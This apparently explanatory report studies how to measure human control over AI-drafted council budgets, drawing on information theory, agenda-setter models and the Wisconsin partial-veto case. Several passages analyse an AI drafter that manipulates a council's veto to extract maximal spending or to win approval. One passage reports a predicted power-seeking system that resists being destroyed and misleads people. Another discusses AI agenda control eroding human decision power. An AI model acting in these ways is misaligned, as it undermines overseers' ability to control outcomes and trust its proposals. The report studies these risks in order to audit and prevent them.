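Goal revelation can also be large while attainment is zero, as with the reversed budget. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example with two equally likely goals. Nine times in ten, a working interface delivers the goal the person pursues. Otherwise, it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer who sees a success learns which goal the person had, which is 1 bit of information, and one who sees the failure learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

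If someone changes the interface so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, the observer can still identify the person's goal nine times in ten, but the person never reaches it.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Attainment of each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

The floor for the working interface is below 0.9 bits because attainment doesn't measure what happens when people fail. If every failure had produced the other goal, attainment would still be 0.9, but goal revelation would be only 0.53 bits.

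The swapped interface has the same defect as the scrambled keyboard that Reddy and colleagues describe. The comparison assumes that people keep acting as they did before the swap, but people can learn a scrambled keyboard, and a council could learn to ask for the opposite of what it wants. It would still have 10 bits and would get its ideal budget every time. High goal revelation with low attainment can therefore indicate a fault that people could work around if they understood it. People who have only a single vote on a fixed draft cannot raise low attainment this way.

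Learning also fails if the AI system responds to people's preferences instead of their instructions. For example, a system might infer from the minutes of earlier meetings what the majority wants and work against it, however the majority words its request. Someone who knew only the bit count could not distinguish this system from one whose menu labels were in the wrong order.

### A veto over a good draft

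Goal revelation can fall short through what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call "aliasing", where different goals lead to the same behaviour, or "ambiguity", where different behaviours lead to the same events. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal, even if the system responds perfectly to behaviour.

The 9 bits of uncertainty that remain after an evenly split vote are all aliasing, while the 4.7 bits that remain when the AI system misreads one item in ten are all ambiguity. Aliasing also occurs when a council is allowed to write every item but always submits the standard budget. It shows only one behaviour whatever it prefers, so a longer form wouldn't help.

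A council that reveals little about its wishes may still be satisfied. The worked example in the table below uses two goals. The strict goal is to get exactly the ideal budget, and the modest goal is to get any budget the council prefers to last year's. Every possible majority prefers its ideal budget to last year's, and last year's to the reverse of its ideal.

| Arrangement | Goal revelation for the ideal | Strict goal attained | Modest goal attained |
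|---|---|---|---|
| Free instruction, no errors | 10 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Vote on a draft that half of the preferences favour | 1 bit | 0.1% | 50% |
| Vote on a draft that 99% of the preferences favour | 0.08 bits | 0.1% | 99% |
| The same popular draft, with no vote | 0 bits | 0.1% | 99% |
| Free instruction, every item reversed | 10 bits | 0% | 0% |

Making the draft more popular lowers the council's control, measured in bits, but raises its chance of getting a budget it likes. Someone who cares mainly about good budgets would prefer the more popular draft.

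Abolishing the vote on the popular draft doesn't change either attainment figure, but it harms the 1% of possible majorities that would have rejected the draft, because they get something worse than last year's budget. Neither kind of goal includes avoiding a bad result, so attainment doesn't measure the protection the veto provides. A goal such as "nothing worse than last year" would include it. Majorities with a veto always attain that goal, while those under the imposed draft attain it 99% of the time.

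A veto can make everyone better off while reducing the number of bits. If the council could see the reversed budget and then reject it, every possible majority would reject it, and last year's budget would stay in force. The specificity of the council's preference would drop from 10 bits to 0.

These examples also show the limits of the theorem. The floor requires goals that exclude one another, as the 1,024 ideals do. The modest goals overlap, since one popular draft satisfies 99% of them, so high attainment no longer guarantees any goal revelation. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a separate floor for overlapping goals, which allows for goals that come true by chance.)

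Individual power has a similar problem. If the goals are broad enough, a council that an AI system provides for can look as powerful as one that steers. With modest goals, the popular draft gives the council 9.99 bits of individual power even without a vote, and perfect steering gives 10. With strict goals, the imposed draft gives 0 bits and steering still gives 10. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which each possible state of the world is its own goal, which would distinguish the two councils. Without that version, an auditor would need to report goal revelation alongside attainment.

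Vetoes and steering can work together. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI system that asks for confirmation before it carries out a command, which lets the person veto a mistaken instruction. In their example, a person wants one of two things, makes a mistake in 10% of responses, and loses 1% of the goal's value with each step of delay. By their formula, attainment is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers attainment slightly, because it gives the person another chance to make a mistake. Heitzig and Potham point out that a system maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because channel capacity doesn't take human mistakes into account.

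Human mistakes also limit how many options are useful. We can apply Heitzig and Potham's formula for an error-prone person to a menu in which each option is someone's goal. For one level of error (β = 3 in their notation, with ζ = 2), the best menu has about 19 options and gives 2.4 bits of individual power. A menu of all 1,024 budgets gives −1.4 bits, because the person would pick the right one only about 2% of the time. Empowerment would be highest with that full menu, at 10 bits.

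### Bits ignore stakes

Suppose a council votes on whether to keep an unsafe dam in use and on which of two colours to paint the library door. If preferences split evenly on both questions, each vote gives 1 bit. In practice, the dam vote would probably give much less. If only one preference in a thousand favours keeping the dam in use, that vote gives 0.01 bits, whereas a choice among eight equally popular colours gives 3 bits. The power to prevent a disaster scores low because almost everyone would use it the same way.

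Individual power doesn't solve this. Heitzig and Potham derive it from axioms that include neutrality, which requires that only the collection of attainments matter, not which goal has which attainment. If someone can make the dam safe or paint the door in any of 100 shades, with certainty in each case, their individual power is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. If they lose the ability to make the dam safe, it is still 6.64 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related distortion, which arises because some goals come in many more variations than others. Whoever draws up the list of goals can give a subject more weight by dividing it into more goals.

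Their measure for a whole population weights bits by who holds them, and gives much more weight to those held by people with little power. At one setting of its parameters, if four people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other three can make up for the loss. But a person's last bit counts the same whether it concerns a dam or a door.

The case for neutrality is that ranking goals by importance requires someone to decide what matters, and an AI system that made this decision could neglect whatever it ranked low. Heitzig and Potham want a measure that a system can calculate mostly from the structure of a situation, without first learning what people value. They suggest that a less neutral version could weight each goal by how likely people are to hold it. That would help with the dam, since nearly everyone wants it to be safe, but some common goals are trivial. Weighting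 by importance would also require estimating what people lose when they fail to reach each goal. For an approval procedure, it is simpler to describe the worst draft that the veto could stop and report the bits separately.

### How often the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the switchboard and the swapped interface to be extreme. To test less contrived cases, they simulated 50,000 random situations in 1,000 groups of 50. In each situation, a person chooses one of eight actions, and each action can lead to any of five outcomes, with randomly generated probabilities. The person's goal can be any of the five outcomes, and they always take the action most likely to achieve it.

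Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The three were in the proven order in every situation. With five equally likely goals, complete revelation would be 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall, 1.69 bits, was ambiguity caused by the random outcomes. Aliasing accounted for only 0.14 bits. It arose when the same action was best for more than one goal, which happened in a third of the situations.

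The simulation also compared which situation in each group of 50 had the highest score. The top situation was the same for empowerment and goal revelation 57.8% of the time, and for goal revelation and the floor 41.8% of the time. Two random picks from 50 would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they liken it to a coin flip. When the top situations for empowerment and goal revelation differed, they were still close. On average, the situation with the most goal revelation ranked above 98% of its group on empowerment. Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

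Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that this set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is somebody's goal, so there is nothing like the useless switches, and no one has swapped the results. The simulated rates of agreement are probably too optimistic for approval of AI-written documents such as budgets, because a budget contains many details that nobody cares about and a single vote has to serve many different wishes.

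### Assistants trained to empower people

Several research groups have trained AI assistants to increase people's empowerment, hoping the assistants could then help without having to guess what people want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. The assistant proposes code, which the programmer accepts or rejects before continuing to type. The researchers trained it on existing programs, using a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make.

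In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. This assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a more conventionally trained assistant.

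These results measure usefulness, not the programmers' control in bits. A higher acceptance rate can mean fewer bits per decision, but the programmers still kept control by typing the parts that the assistant left open. A council could divide the work the same way by letting an AI system draft the routine passages and leave blanks where majorities are likely to differ. But text that is predictable for most people can be wrong for someone with an unusual aim, who would then depend on the veto.

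Empowering one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, the user it served and a bystander on a small grid with movable boxes. They tested four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. Some assistants blocked the bystander's path, and one left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

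Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had lowered it and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A similar conflict could arise if an AI system's budget drafts gave a mayor more control by leaving the council less to decide.

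Both projects use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information for one particular way of behaving rather than the maximum over all ways of behaving. It avoids the switchboard problem if the calculation uses goal-directed behaviour, since someone who only tries the doors generates no information through the switches. It doesn't fix the swapped interface, because actions there carry as much information as before.

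Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems promote individual people's power instead, without maximising it too hard. The evidence so far is theory and small examples. An earlier paper on the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), mentions a learning experiment in a gridworld and calls for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings. Heitzig and Potham also expect some unwelcome behaviour. A system pursuing their measure would usually let people pause it but try to stop them from destroying it, and it might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them reach more goals.

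Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself. They warn that a system scored on attainment can game the choice of goals. For example, if the council's only listed goals were to receive a budget on time and have it add up correctly, an AI system could score perfectly however it allocated the money. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and a possible repair.

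## What happens when the proposer anticipates the veto?

In most of the examples so far, the AI system wrote its draft without considering what the council would accept. An AI system trained on past approvals could instead predict the limits of what the council would accept and draft within them. The council's preference then affects the budget before anyone votes, so the 1-bit ceiling for a single vote no longer applies.

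Political economists worked out the consequences for human officials decades ago. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible but needs the voters' approval. The official makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the voters reject it, spending defaults to a level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call this official the agenda setter. Agenda control is the power to decide which options others can choose from. The setter may mean well, as in their typical case of a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the schools need more money.

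### The largest budget the council will accept

Let v be the amount the council would most like to spend and q the fallback. Suppose the council judges any budget by its distance from v, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If q is below v, the council is indifferent between q and an amount equally far above v, which is

v + (v − q) = 2v − q

A vetoer whose preferred outcome is v accepts any proposal at least as close to v as the fallback q is, which means anything from q up to 2v − q. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent voter says yes. A council that wants to spend £5 million accepts up to £10 million if the fallback is nothing, but only up to £6 million if the fallback is £4 million.

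Suppose the fallback is zero and v is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from 1 to 8. The AI system aims for the highest spending it can get. If it knows v, it drafts a budget of 2v and the council approves it. The eight possible results are equally likely, so the council's preference has 3 bits of specificity, as many as if the council had set the amount itself. But whatever the value of v, the approved budget is as far from what the council wants as no budget at all. A council that wants £5 million, for example, gets £10 million.

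If the AI system doesn't know v, it has to weigh the size of the budget against the risk of rejection. A draft of £8 million passes if v is at least 4, which happens five times in eight, so average spending is £5 million. A draft of £10 million passes half the time and gives the same average. Every other draft gives a lower one. The outcome carries 0.95 bits of information about the council's preference with the £8 million draft and 1 bit with the £10 million draft.

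The table adds two intermediate cases in which the AI system has a rough forecast. When two drafts would serve the system equally well, it uses the smaller one.

| What the AI system knows about v | Bits | Approval rate | Average spending | Average distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 62.5% | £5m | £2m |
| Whether v is 1–4 or 5–8 | 1.41 | 87.5% | £6.5m | £2.25m |
| Whether v is 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8 | 2 | 100% | £8m | £3.5m |
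| The exact value | 3 | 100% | £9m | £4.5m |

Better forecasts raise the bit count and the approval rate but move budgets further from what the council wants. Someone who looked only at those two figures would conclude that the system was serving the council better.

The 3 bits in the bottom row depend on the veto, even though the council never uses it. Without a veto, the AI system would spend as much as it could regardless of what the council wanted, so the council's preference would have 0 bits of influence. An unused veto can therefore shape a budget in detail, but the council may not benefit from that influence, as with the reversed budget in the previous section.

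The bit count also depends on when the preference changes. Suppose an experimenter redraws v at random on the morning of the vote, after a well-informed AI system has written its draft for the old value. Only the vote can reflect the new preference, which has an average of 0.70 bits of influence on the outcome, given the draft. It has 3 bits only if the system can revise its forecast, for example by reading the minutes of a newly elected council.

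### Why the fallback matters so much

Romer and Rosenthal's central result is that a worse fallback leads to a larger approved budget. In the worked example with a fully informed AI system, if the fallback rises from zero to £4 million, every council that wants £4 million or less gets exactly £4 million, because it would reject anything higher. Councils that want £5, £6, £7 or £8 million get £6, £8, £10 or £12 million respectively. The council's preference has 2 bits of influence on the budget instead of 3, but the average distance between the budget and the council's wish falls from £4.5 million to £2 million.

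Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve. If the bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes.

They apply the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, under which a programme's funding ends unless the legislature renews it. This seemingly strict rule may strengthen the agency that writes the proposal, because legislators who are unwilling to let an essential programme close will approve almost any budget for it.

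The model is testable because its prediction differs from that of ordinary majority voting. Romer and Rosenthal argue that the budget should settle at what the median voter wants when rival proposals compete freely, and that the fallback should affect it only when one official controls the agenda.

Oregon offered a way to tell these apart. Each year, its school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a certain amount. That amount started from a base related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so by 1978 it was about 37 times the original base. Bases varied widely, and many districts had a fallback of zero. These differences had nothing to do with current spending, and school boards couldn't alter them. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a large base in 1916 would spend less than districts with a small one. Romer and Rosenthal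 were still developing the statistical test when they published the model, so the 1978 paper provides only a research design and a prediction.

An auditor could use the same design on an AI drafter. A system that optimises for the council's preference drafts a budget of v, while one that maximises spending drafts 2v − q. If both systems can predict v exactly, the council approves every draft from either one, and both sets of drafts carry 3 bits of information about the council's preference. But if the town raises the fallback, q, by £1 million, the first system's draft stays the same and the second's falls by £1 million.

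The test isn't conclusive, because a council's wishes may depend on the fallback, and a system may pursue an aim other than higher spending. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) stresses how restrictive the model's assumptions are. To predict an outcome, one has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules allow, who knows what, and whether voters look ahead.

### Vetoes that point only one way

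US presidents face a similar situation. Congress writes the spending bills, the president can sign or veto them, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Ignoring overrides, suppose Congress wants to spend $8 billion on a programme that gets nothing if no bill passes. A president who wants $3 billion can hold spending to $6 billion, because Congress knows that anything higher would provoke a veto. But one who wants $20 billion gets only $8 billion, because a veto would leave the programme with nothing.

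The veto can thus restrain a proposer who wants to spend more than the president does, but it can't push spending above what the proposer wants. In this example, every president who wants at least $4 billion gets the same bill. If the president's ideal is equally likely to be any whole number of billions from 1 to 8, the preference carries 3 bits, of which 1.55 reach the final bill. The other 1.45 are lost because Congress doesn't want to spend more than $8 billion. A council would find it equally hard to get larger budgets from an AI system that preferred small ones.

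In this model, Congress knows exactly what the president will sign, so it never provokes a veto. Real presidents do veto bills, and one explanation is that Congress is often unsure what the president will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) cites a 2004 survey by the political scientists Cameron and McCarty on the importance of this uncertainty, and examines what a proposer should do about it.

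### When a proposer does better by offering a menu

Kartik and colleagues compare every procedure the proposer could commit to, including several rounds of talks, rather than assuming a single offer. Without lotteries, each procedure is equivalent to a menu from which the veto holder picks one option or refuses them all. The proposer never loses by including its own ideal option in the menu, and it doesn't need to offer options that lie beyond it.

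The other options on the menu depend on what the proposer believes about v. Under full delegation, the most generous menu, the veto holder may choose any amount between the fallback and the proposer's ideal. This is best for the proposer if higher values of v within that range are less likely than lower ones, or if the proposer is sufficiently averse to risk. At the other extreme, the proposer offers only its own ideal, which can be best if higher values are more likely and the proposer cares only about the average result.

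The reason is that removing the middle options from a menu forces veto holders who would have chosen one of them to take the option just above the gap or the one just below it. If more of them are near the lower end, more move down, which is bad for a proposer who wants a higher option.

A worked example shows how much both sides can gain. Suppose the fallback is zero, the AI system aims for £12 million, and the council's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and £12 million. The system penalises each result by the square of its distance from £12 million, so large shortfalls count disproportionately.

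| What the AI system does | Average squared shortfall | Average distance from the council's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best single offer, £8m | 59 | £2m |
| Offers every amount up to £12m | 48 | £0 |
| Learns v, then makes the highest acceptable offer up to £12m | 24 | £3m |

A third of possible councils would reject the single offer, and avoiding those rejections is worth more to the AI system than the money it gives up by offering a menu. The council also gains, because it can choose exactly what it wants. If the menu listed amounts in steps of £1 million, the council's choice would carry about 3.7 bits of information, compared with 0.92 for its response to the single offer.

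The bottom row shows why an AI system might stop offering menus. Once it knows v, it does better with a single well-aimed draft than with any menu. Kartik and colleagues prove a related result for menus that run from some minimum up to the proposer's ideal. If the veto holder becomes more likely to share the proposer's aims, the proposer has less reason to fear a veto, so it does best to raise the minimum, which leaves the veto holder less choice. By contrast, when a manager delegates to an expert, the expert tends to get more freedom as their aims converge.

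An AI system may offer the council several drafts because it can't reliably predict what would pass, rather than out of respect for the council's judgement. In that case, the choice could disappear as its forecasts improve. A town that wants its council to have a choice of drafts should write that into its procedure.

### Coming back after a rejection

A proposer who doesn't know v can also learn it by making offers and seeing which are rejected. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extend their model to uncertain turnout and to a setter who exploits a series of elections. In the worked example with eight possible values of v, an AI system could start at £16 million and come down by £2 million after each rejection. A council that accepted the first tolerable draft would get 2v, the same amount a fully informed system would have given it.

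A shrewder council would reject some tolerable drafts to get a better one, and the proposer would expect this. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) analyses repeated offers when both sides reason this way. It proves that if both sides are patient enough, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which the proposer does nearly as well as it would with the best menu, or better.

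Groups are easier to exploit than single veto holders, because the majority can change from one vote to the next. Suppose £9 million is divided equally among three councillors' districts, and an agenda setter wants the money for its own project. Each proposal that passes becomes the new fallback.

| Vote | District A | District B | District C | Setter's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £3m | £3m | £3m | £0 |
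| After A and B approve | £4m | £4m | £0 | £1m |
| After A and C approve | £5m | £0 | £1m | £3m |
| After B and C approve | £0 | £1m | £2m | £6m |

Every proposal makes two of the three districts better off than the one before, yet after three votes all three have less than they started with. These councillors look only one step ahead, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that the agenda setter can get its favourite outcome even when voters anticipate later proposals. It does so in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback, and even if it can't make binding promises. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when a group divides money and in many other settings with a rich set of options. Where the condition holds, the voters' preferences have 0 bits of influence over the final result, although each vote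 is free and its outcome depends on what the voters want.

A council can protect itself by limiting how often a drafter may return to the same question, or by letting its own members submit rival proposals.

### Drafts written to win approval

An AI system can depart from the council's wishes without aiming for higher spending. Its only aim might be approval, for example after training on a record of accepted and rejected drafts. If the council wants £5 million and the fallback is zero, any draft up to £10 million will pass. A system that can predict this gains nothing in approval by choosing £5 million over £2 million or £9 million, so its choice may depend on other habits, such as imitating earlier budgets.

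If a system cares only about approval and doesn't know v, its safest proposal is a small change. In the example with eight possible values, every council accepts a draft of £2 million, so the approval rate is 100% and the outcome carries 0 bits of information about the council's preference. The average distance from v is £2.75 million, compared with £2 million when an uninformed system risks proposing £8 million. A system that cares only about approval may therefore serve the council less well than one that openly wants to spend more.

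*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a paper on AI mediators, uses the same simple voter. Agents vote on a mediator's proposal by comparing how far it and the status quo are from their ideal. In one version, the vote is probabilistic and a parameter makes agents more altruistic. A mediator that can predict these votes could look for a fair compromise or for the most one-sided proposal that would still pass. The voting rule is the same in both cases, so any protection against one-sided proposals has to come from the mediator's aims or from competing proposals.

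Councils can also respond by hiding what they want. If the fallback is zero and a council that wants £6 million convinces a spending-maximising system that it wants £3 million, the system will draft a budget of £6 million. With such a system, a council does best by claiming an ideal halfway between the fallback and its true ideal. This fails if the system expects it, and it backfires if the system tries to give the council what it wants, because the system would then draft £3 million. It is also hard for an elected council, which has to tell its voters what it stands for. Still, it gives people a reason to care how much an AI drafter can learn about what they would accept, as opposed to what they want.

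### A veto that can rewrite the draft

The Wisconsin governor's veto comes much closer to steering. The state's constitution lets the governor approve spending bills "in whole or in part", and the State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers* notes that no other state has interpreted such a power so broadly. Governors have used it to rewrite provisions by crossing out individual words and characters.

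In 2023 Governor Tony Evers proposed letting school districts raise their revenue per pupil by $350 in one year and $650 in the next, with later increases tied to inflation. The legislature instead passed a bill that allowed increases of $325 in 2023–24 and 2024–25 and none afterwards. Evers struck out words and digits, including the "20" and the hyphen in "2024–25", which extended the annual increases from two years to 402, ending in 2425. The state senate voted to override him, but the assembly declined to vote on the override.

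The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by four votes to three in *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025). Under the court's earlier decisions, the governor may strike text from a spending bill if what remains is a complete and workable law on the same subject. A governor may not make a new word by striking letters, or a new sentence by joining parts of several. The challengers argued that 402 years can't be a "part" of two years, but the majority rejected this because the court had applied that sense of "part" only to sums of money. The challengers also argued that the ban on making new words covers new numbers, which the majority rejected because digits aren't letters.

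Striking two of the six digits in "2024–25" can leave any of eight end years from 2024 onward: 2024, 2025, 2042, 2045, 2225, 2242, 2245 and 2425. Evers chose the latest. If a governor were equally likely to prefer each year, and the courts accepted every version, the date alone would give 3 bits of choice. A veto on the whole bill would give at most 1 bit.

He could make the increase last four centuries, but he still couldn't restore the $650 or the link to inflation, because the bill didn't contain the words he needed. The court allows a governor to write in a new figure only to reduce an appropriation. An editor who can only delete depends on what the drafter wrote, and so has fine control over some features of the result and none over others.

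The drafter can anticipate this kind of veto as well. The court pointed out that legislators may keep provisions out of spending bills or word them with the governor's powers in mind. Dates written in words would leave a governor only letters, with no digits to rearrange.

The legislature also changed the rules. In November 2026, voters approved, by 50.7% to 49.3%, a constitutional amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to create or raise taxes or fees, or to authorise such increases (WXPR, *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here's what that means*, 2026). It doesn't undo the 2023 veto. Earlier amendments had restricted the kinds of text a governor could strike, while this one rules out certain results. Evers's predecessor, Scott Walker, had used the veto similarly in 2017, stretching a one-year restriction on school taxes to 1,001 years.

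For AI-prepared documents, the case suggests that a right to delete is much weaker than a right to insert, particularly if the AI can predict what people might delete.

### Who can decide, and over what

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study human influence by starting from the people who hold power instead of the information in their preferences. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and focus on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if all their members agree. A minimal coalition is one that would no longer be decisive if any member left. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

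They describe three ways AI can erode human agency. People can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can gain decision-making power alongside them, or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide. They call the third AI agenda control. It is hard to notice because people never see the options that the AI system has left out, as Boudreaux explains in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by RAND, the research organisation where both authors work.

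Coalition metrics can detect a loss of power that a bit count does not. Suppose a council of five decides by majority, so it has ten minimal coalitions of three people. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human. If the AI members always vote with the human majority, the humans' joint preference has as many bits as before. Yet the three humans can now overrule the AI members only if they are unanimous. The composition of the coalitions shows what would happen if the AI members stopped cooperating, which a bit count taken while they cooperate does not.

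Bits are the better measure of what a coalition can bring about. A human council that votes once on a finished draft has the same ten minimal coalitions as a council that writes every line. If an auditor considers only the choice between the draft and the fallback, coalition metrics don't distinguish the two councils, and the auditor misses the AI system's control of the agenda. The auditor can detect that control by also counting budgets that nobody drafted. The voting procedure doesn't let any group of councillors adopt one of those budgets without the AI system, so every coalition that can adopt one includes it.

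Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so an auditor has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

Boudreaux also suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. The agenda-setter model shows why override rates are ambiguous. In the earlier table, rejections fell from 37.5% to zero as the AI system got better at exploiting the council, but they would also fall to zero if it got better at proposing what the council wants. Varying the fallback could help an auditor tell the two cases apart.

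Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. In the agenda-setter model, that expertise is useful even if nobody needs to take back control. A council whose staff can still write a decent budget has a tolerable fallback if it rejects an AI system's proposal, which limits what the system can get it to approve.

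## How could human control be measured in working systems, and what has been measured?

A researcher can measure how much control people have over a working AI system by assigning them different preferences and comparing the outcomes. Existing records are a poor substitute because they cover only the preferences people happened to have, and don't separate the effects of those preferences from everything else going on at the time. Most data on AI systems in use count approvals, interruptions and edits. These counts can set an upper limit on how many bits of control people have, but only under assumptions that researchers can't check from the logs.

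### An experiment with assigned preferences

Suppose a town has to settle three budget items, each with two options. There are eight possible budgets, and last year's budget, the fallback, is a ninth outcome. The researcher writes eight briefs, each with one budget as the ideal and a list of what the participant will earn from each of the nine outcomes. The payments give participants a reason to act on the brief, so assigning a brief works as a preference intervention.

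Each participant draws a brief at random and then uses one form of control over the AI system, such as a single vote on a draft. The system must not have access to the brief. If the researcher wants the result to include anticipation by the system, it should get only the clues it would have in real use, such as the minutes of an earlier discussion.

The researcher keeps the model version, its instructions, the fallback and the time limit the same in every session, and the system has no memory of earlier sessions. After 200 sessions, the researcher has a table with a row for each preference and a column for each outcome. The proportions in the table give the specificity of the preference under that form of control.

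The researcher can then repeat the sessions with another form of control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) lists several that an experiment could compare. A person might reject an AI system's decision about a particular case, modify it, or change the data, thresholds or rules behind it. In one example, an AI system warns that a pump in an industrial plant needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The operator can ignore the warning, which is a veto, or raise the amount of fluctuation that triggers it. A threshold with eight settings could give up to 3 bits, but choosing a setting takes more thought than ignoring the warning. Herrmann also distinguishes the options by mental effort, so an experiment should record how long people take as well as the outcomes they get.

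McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, come close to this design. Participants played a cooking game with an AI partner whose controls could discourage, leave alone or encourage each of three behaviours, such as putting onions in the pot. This gives 27 possible settings, or up to 4.75 bits of control. The researchers varied whether participants could see and use the controls. People rated the partner as more effective and more enjoyable when they could direct it. These ratings measure how people feel about control. To measure how many of the 4.75 bits people can use, a researcher would assign each participant a preferred style of play and record how the partner behaves.

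A researcher can use one table to calculate figures for several intervention distributions by reweighting its rows after the sessions. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used in their simulations, finds the weights that give the channel capacity. Some distributions still need new sessions, because the distribution can affect behaviour. If nearly everyone wants the same budget, a system with a memory may adapt to that budget, and people who have approved fifty good drafts may stop reading new ones.

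### How chance can look like control

An interface that ignores people and picks one of the nine outcomes at random has a specificity of zero. In an experiment, it would appear to have more. With about 25 sessions per brief, chance will produce a few more library budgets under one brief than under another, and the formula counts these accidents as information. For n sessions, the average error in bits is roughly

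(rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (2n ln 2)

With 8 preferences, 9 outcomes and 200 sessions, this comes to 56/277, or about 0.2 bits. A real veto with an approval rate of 0.97 has 0.19 bits, so the useless interface would appear to give slightly more control than the veto.

The error is larger for forms of control with more possible outcomes. A vote that ignored the preference and had only two outcomes would appear to have about 0.025 bits. An uncorrected comparison would therefore favour free instruction over a veto even if neither gave people any control.

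A permutation test shows how much of an estimate could be due to chance. The researcher keeps the 200 outcomes as they are, shuffles the briefs among the sessions, and recalculates the mutual information. Shuffling breaks any link between preference and outcome, so any mutual information that remains is error. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance alone gives an estimate as high as the real one. In the example with nine outcomes, about one shuffle in twenty would exceed a value a little under 0.3 bits, so a result of 0.25 bits would be weak evidence of any control.

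The researcher could also subtract the expected error, but the formula for that error assumes that every preference can lead to every outcome. If the interface works perfectly, only 8 of the 72 combinations occur. With 25 sessions for each brief, the estimate would be exactly 3 bits, and subtracting 0.2 bits would understate the person's control. Running more sessions avoids this problem, since 2,000 sessions reduce the error for the useless interface to 0.02 bits.

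Running enough sessions to measure control over the full ten-item budget is impractical, because a table of 1,024 preferences and 1,025 outcomes would need about 7.6 million sessions to bring the error down to 0.1 bits. The researcher could instead build a small table for each item, comparing the form the participant wanted with the form the town adopted. With 200 sessions, the error for all ten tables together is about 0.04 bits. If the briefs set the ten items independently, the sum of the ten true figures can't exceed the total control. The sum can fall well short, though, when people vote on the whole package at once.

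### Interfaces trained by mutual information

Reddy and colleagues faced the same shortage of data when they scored computer and robot interfaces. They trained a neural network to tell real pairs of commands and results from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound on mutual information. They scored the network on data it had not seen during training, so that memorising chance patterns would not raise its score. They also stopped the training early to avoid keeping users waiting. This was acceptable for ranking interfaces, which was all they needed, but it makes their scores unsuitable as estimates of bits of control.

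In each of the five kinds of task that Reddy and colleagues examined, people performed best with the highest-scoring interface. The researchers then used the score to build interfaces from scratch. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the software distorted. The interface began with random settings, and after every few attempts the software tried new settings that it predicted would raise the score. In under 30 minutes, without being given the targets, it found an interface that let people reach them faster than a random one did.

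Related work has mostly moved to assistants that preserve or increase people's influence over what happens next. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace this work from a 2020 proposal that rewarded an assistant for the variety of situations a person could reach, to a 2024 method that maximises the influence of a person's actions without inferring what the person wants. They point out that measuring whether people reach their goals would detect scrambled controls without relying on erratic commands, which the 2022 interface score depends on.

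### What simulated users leave out

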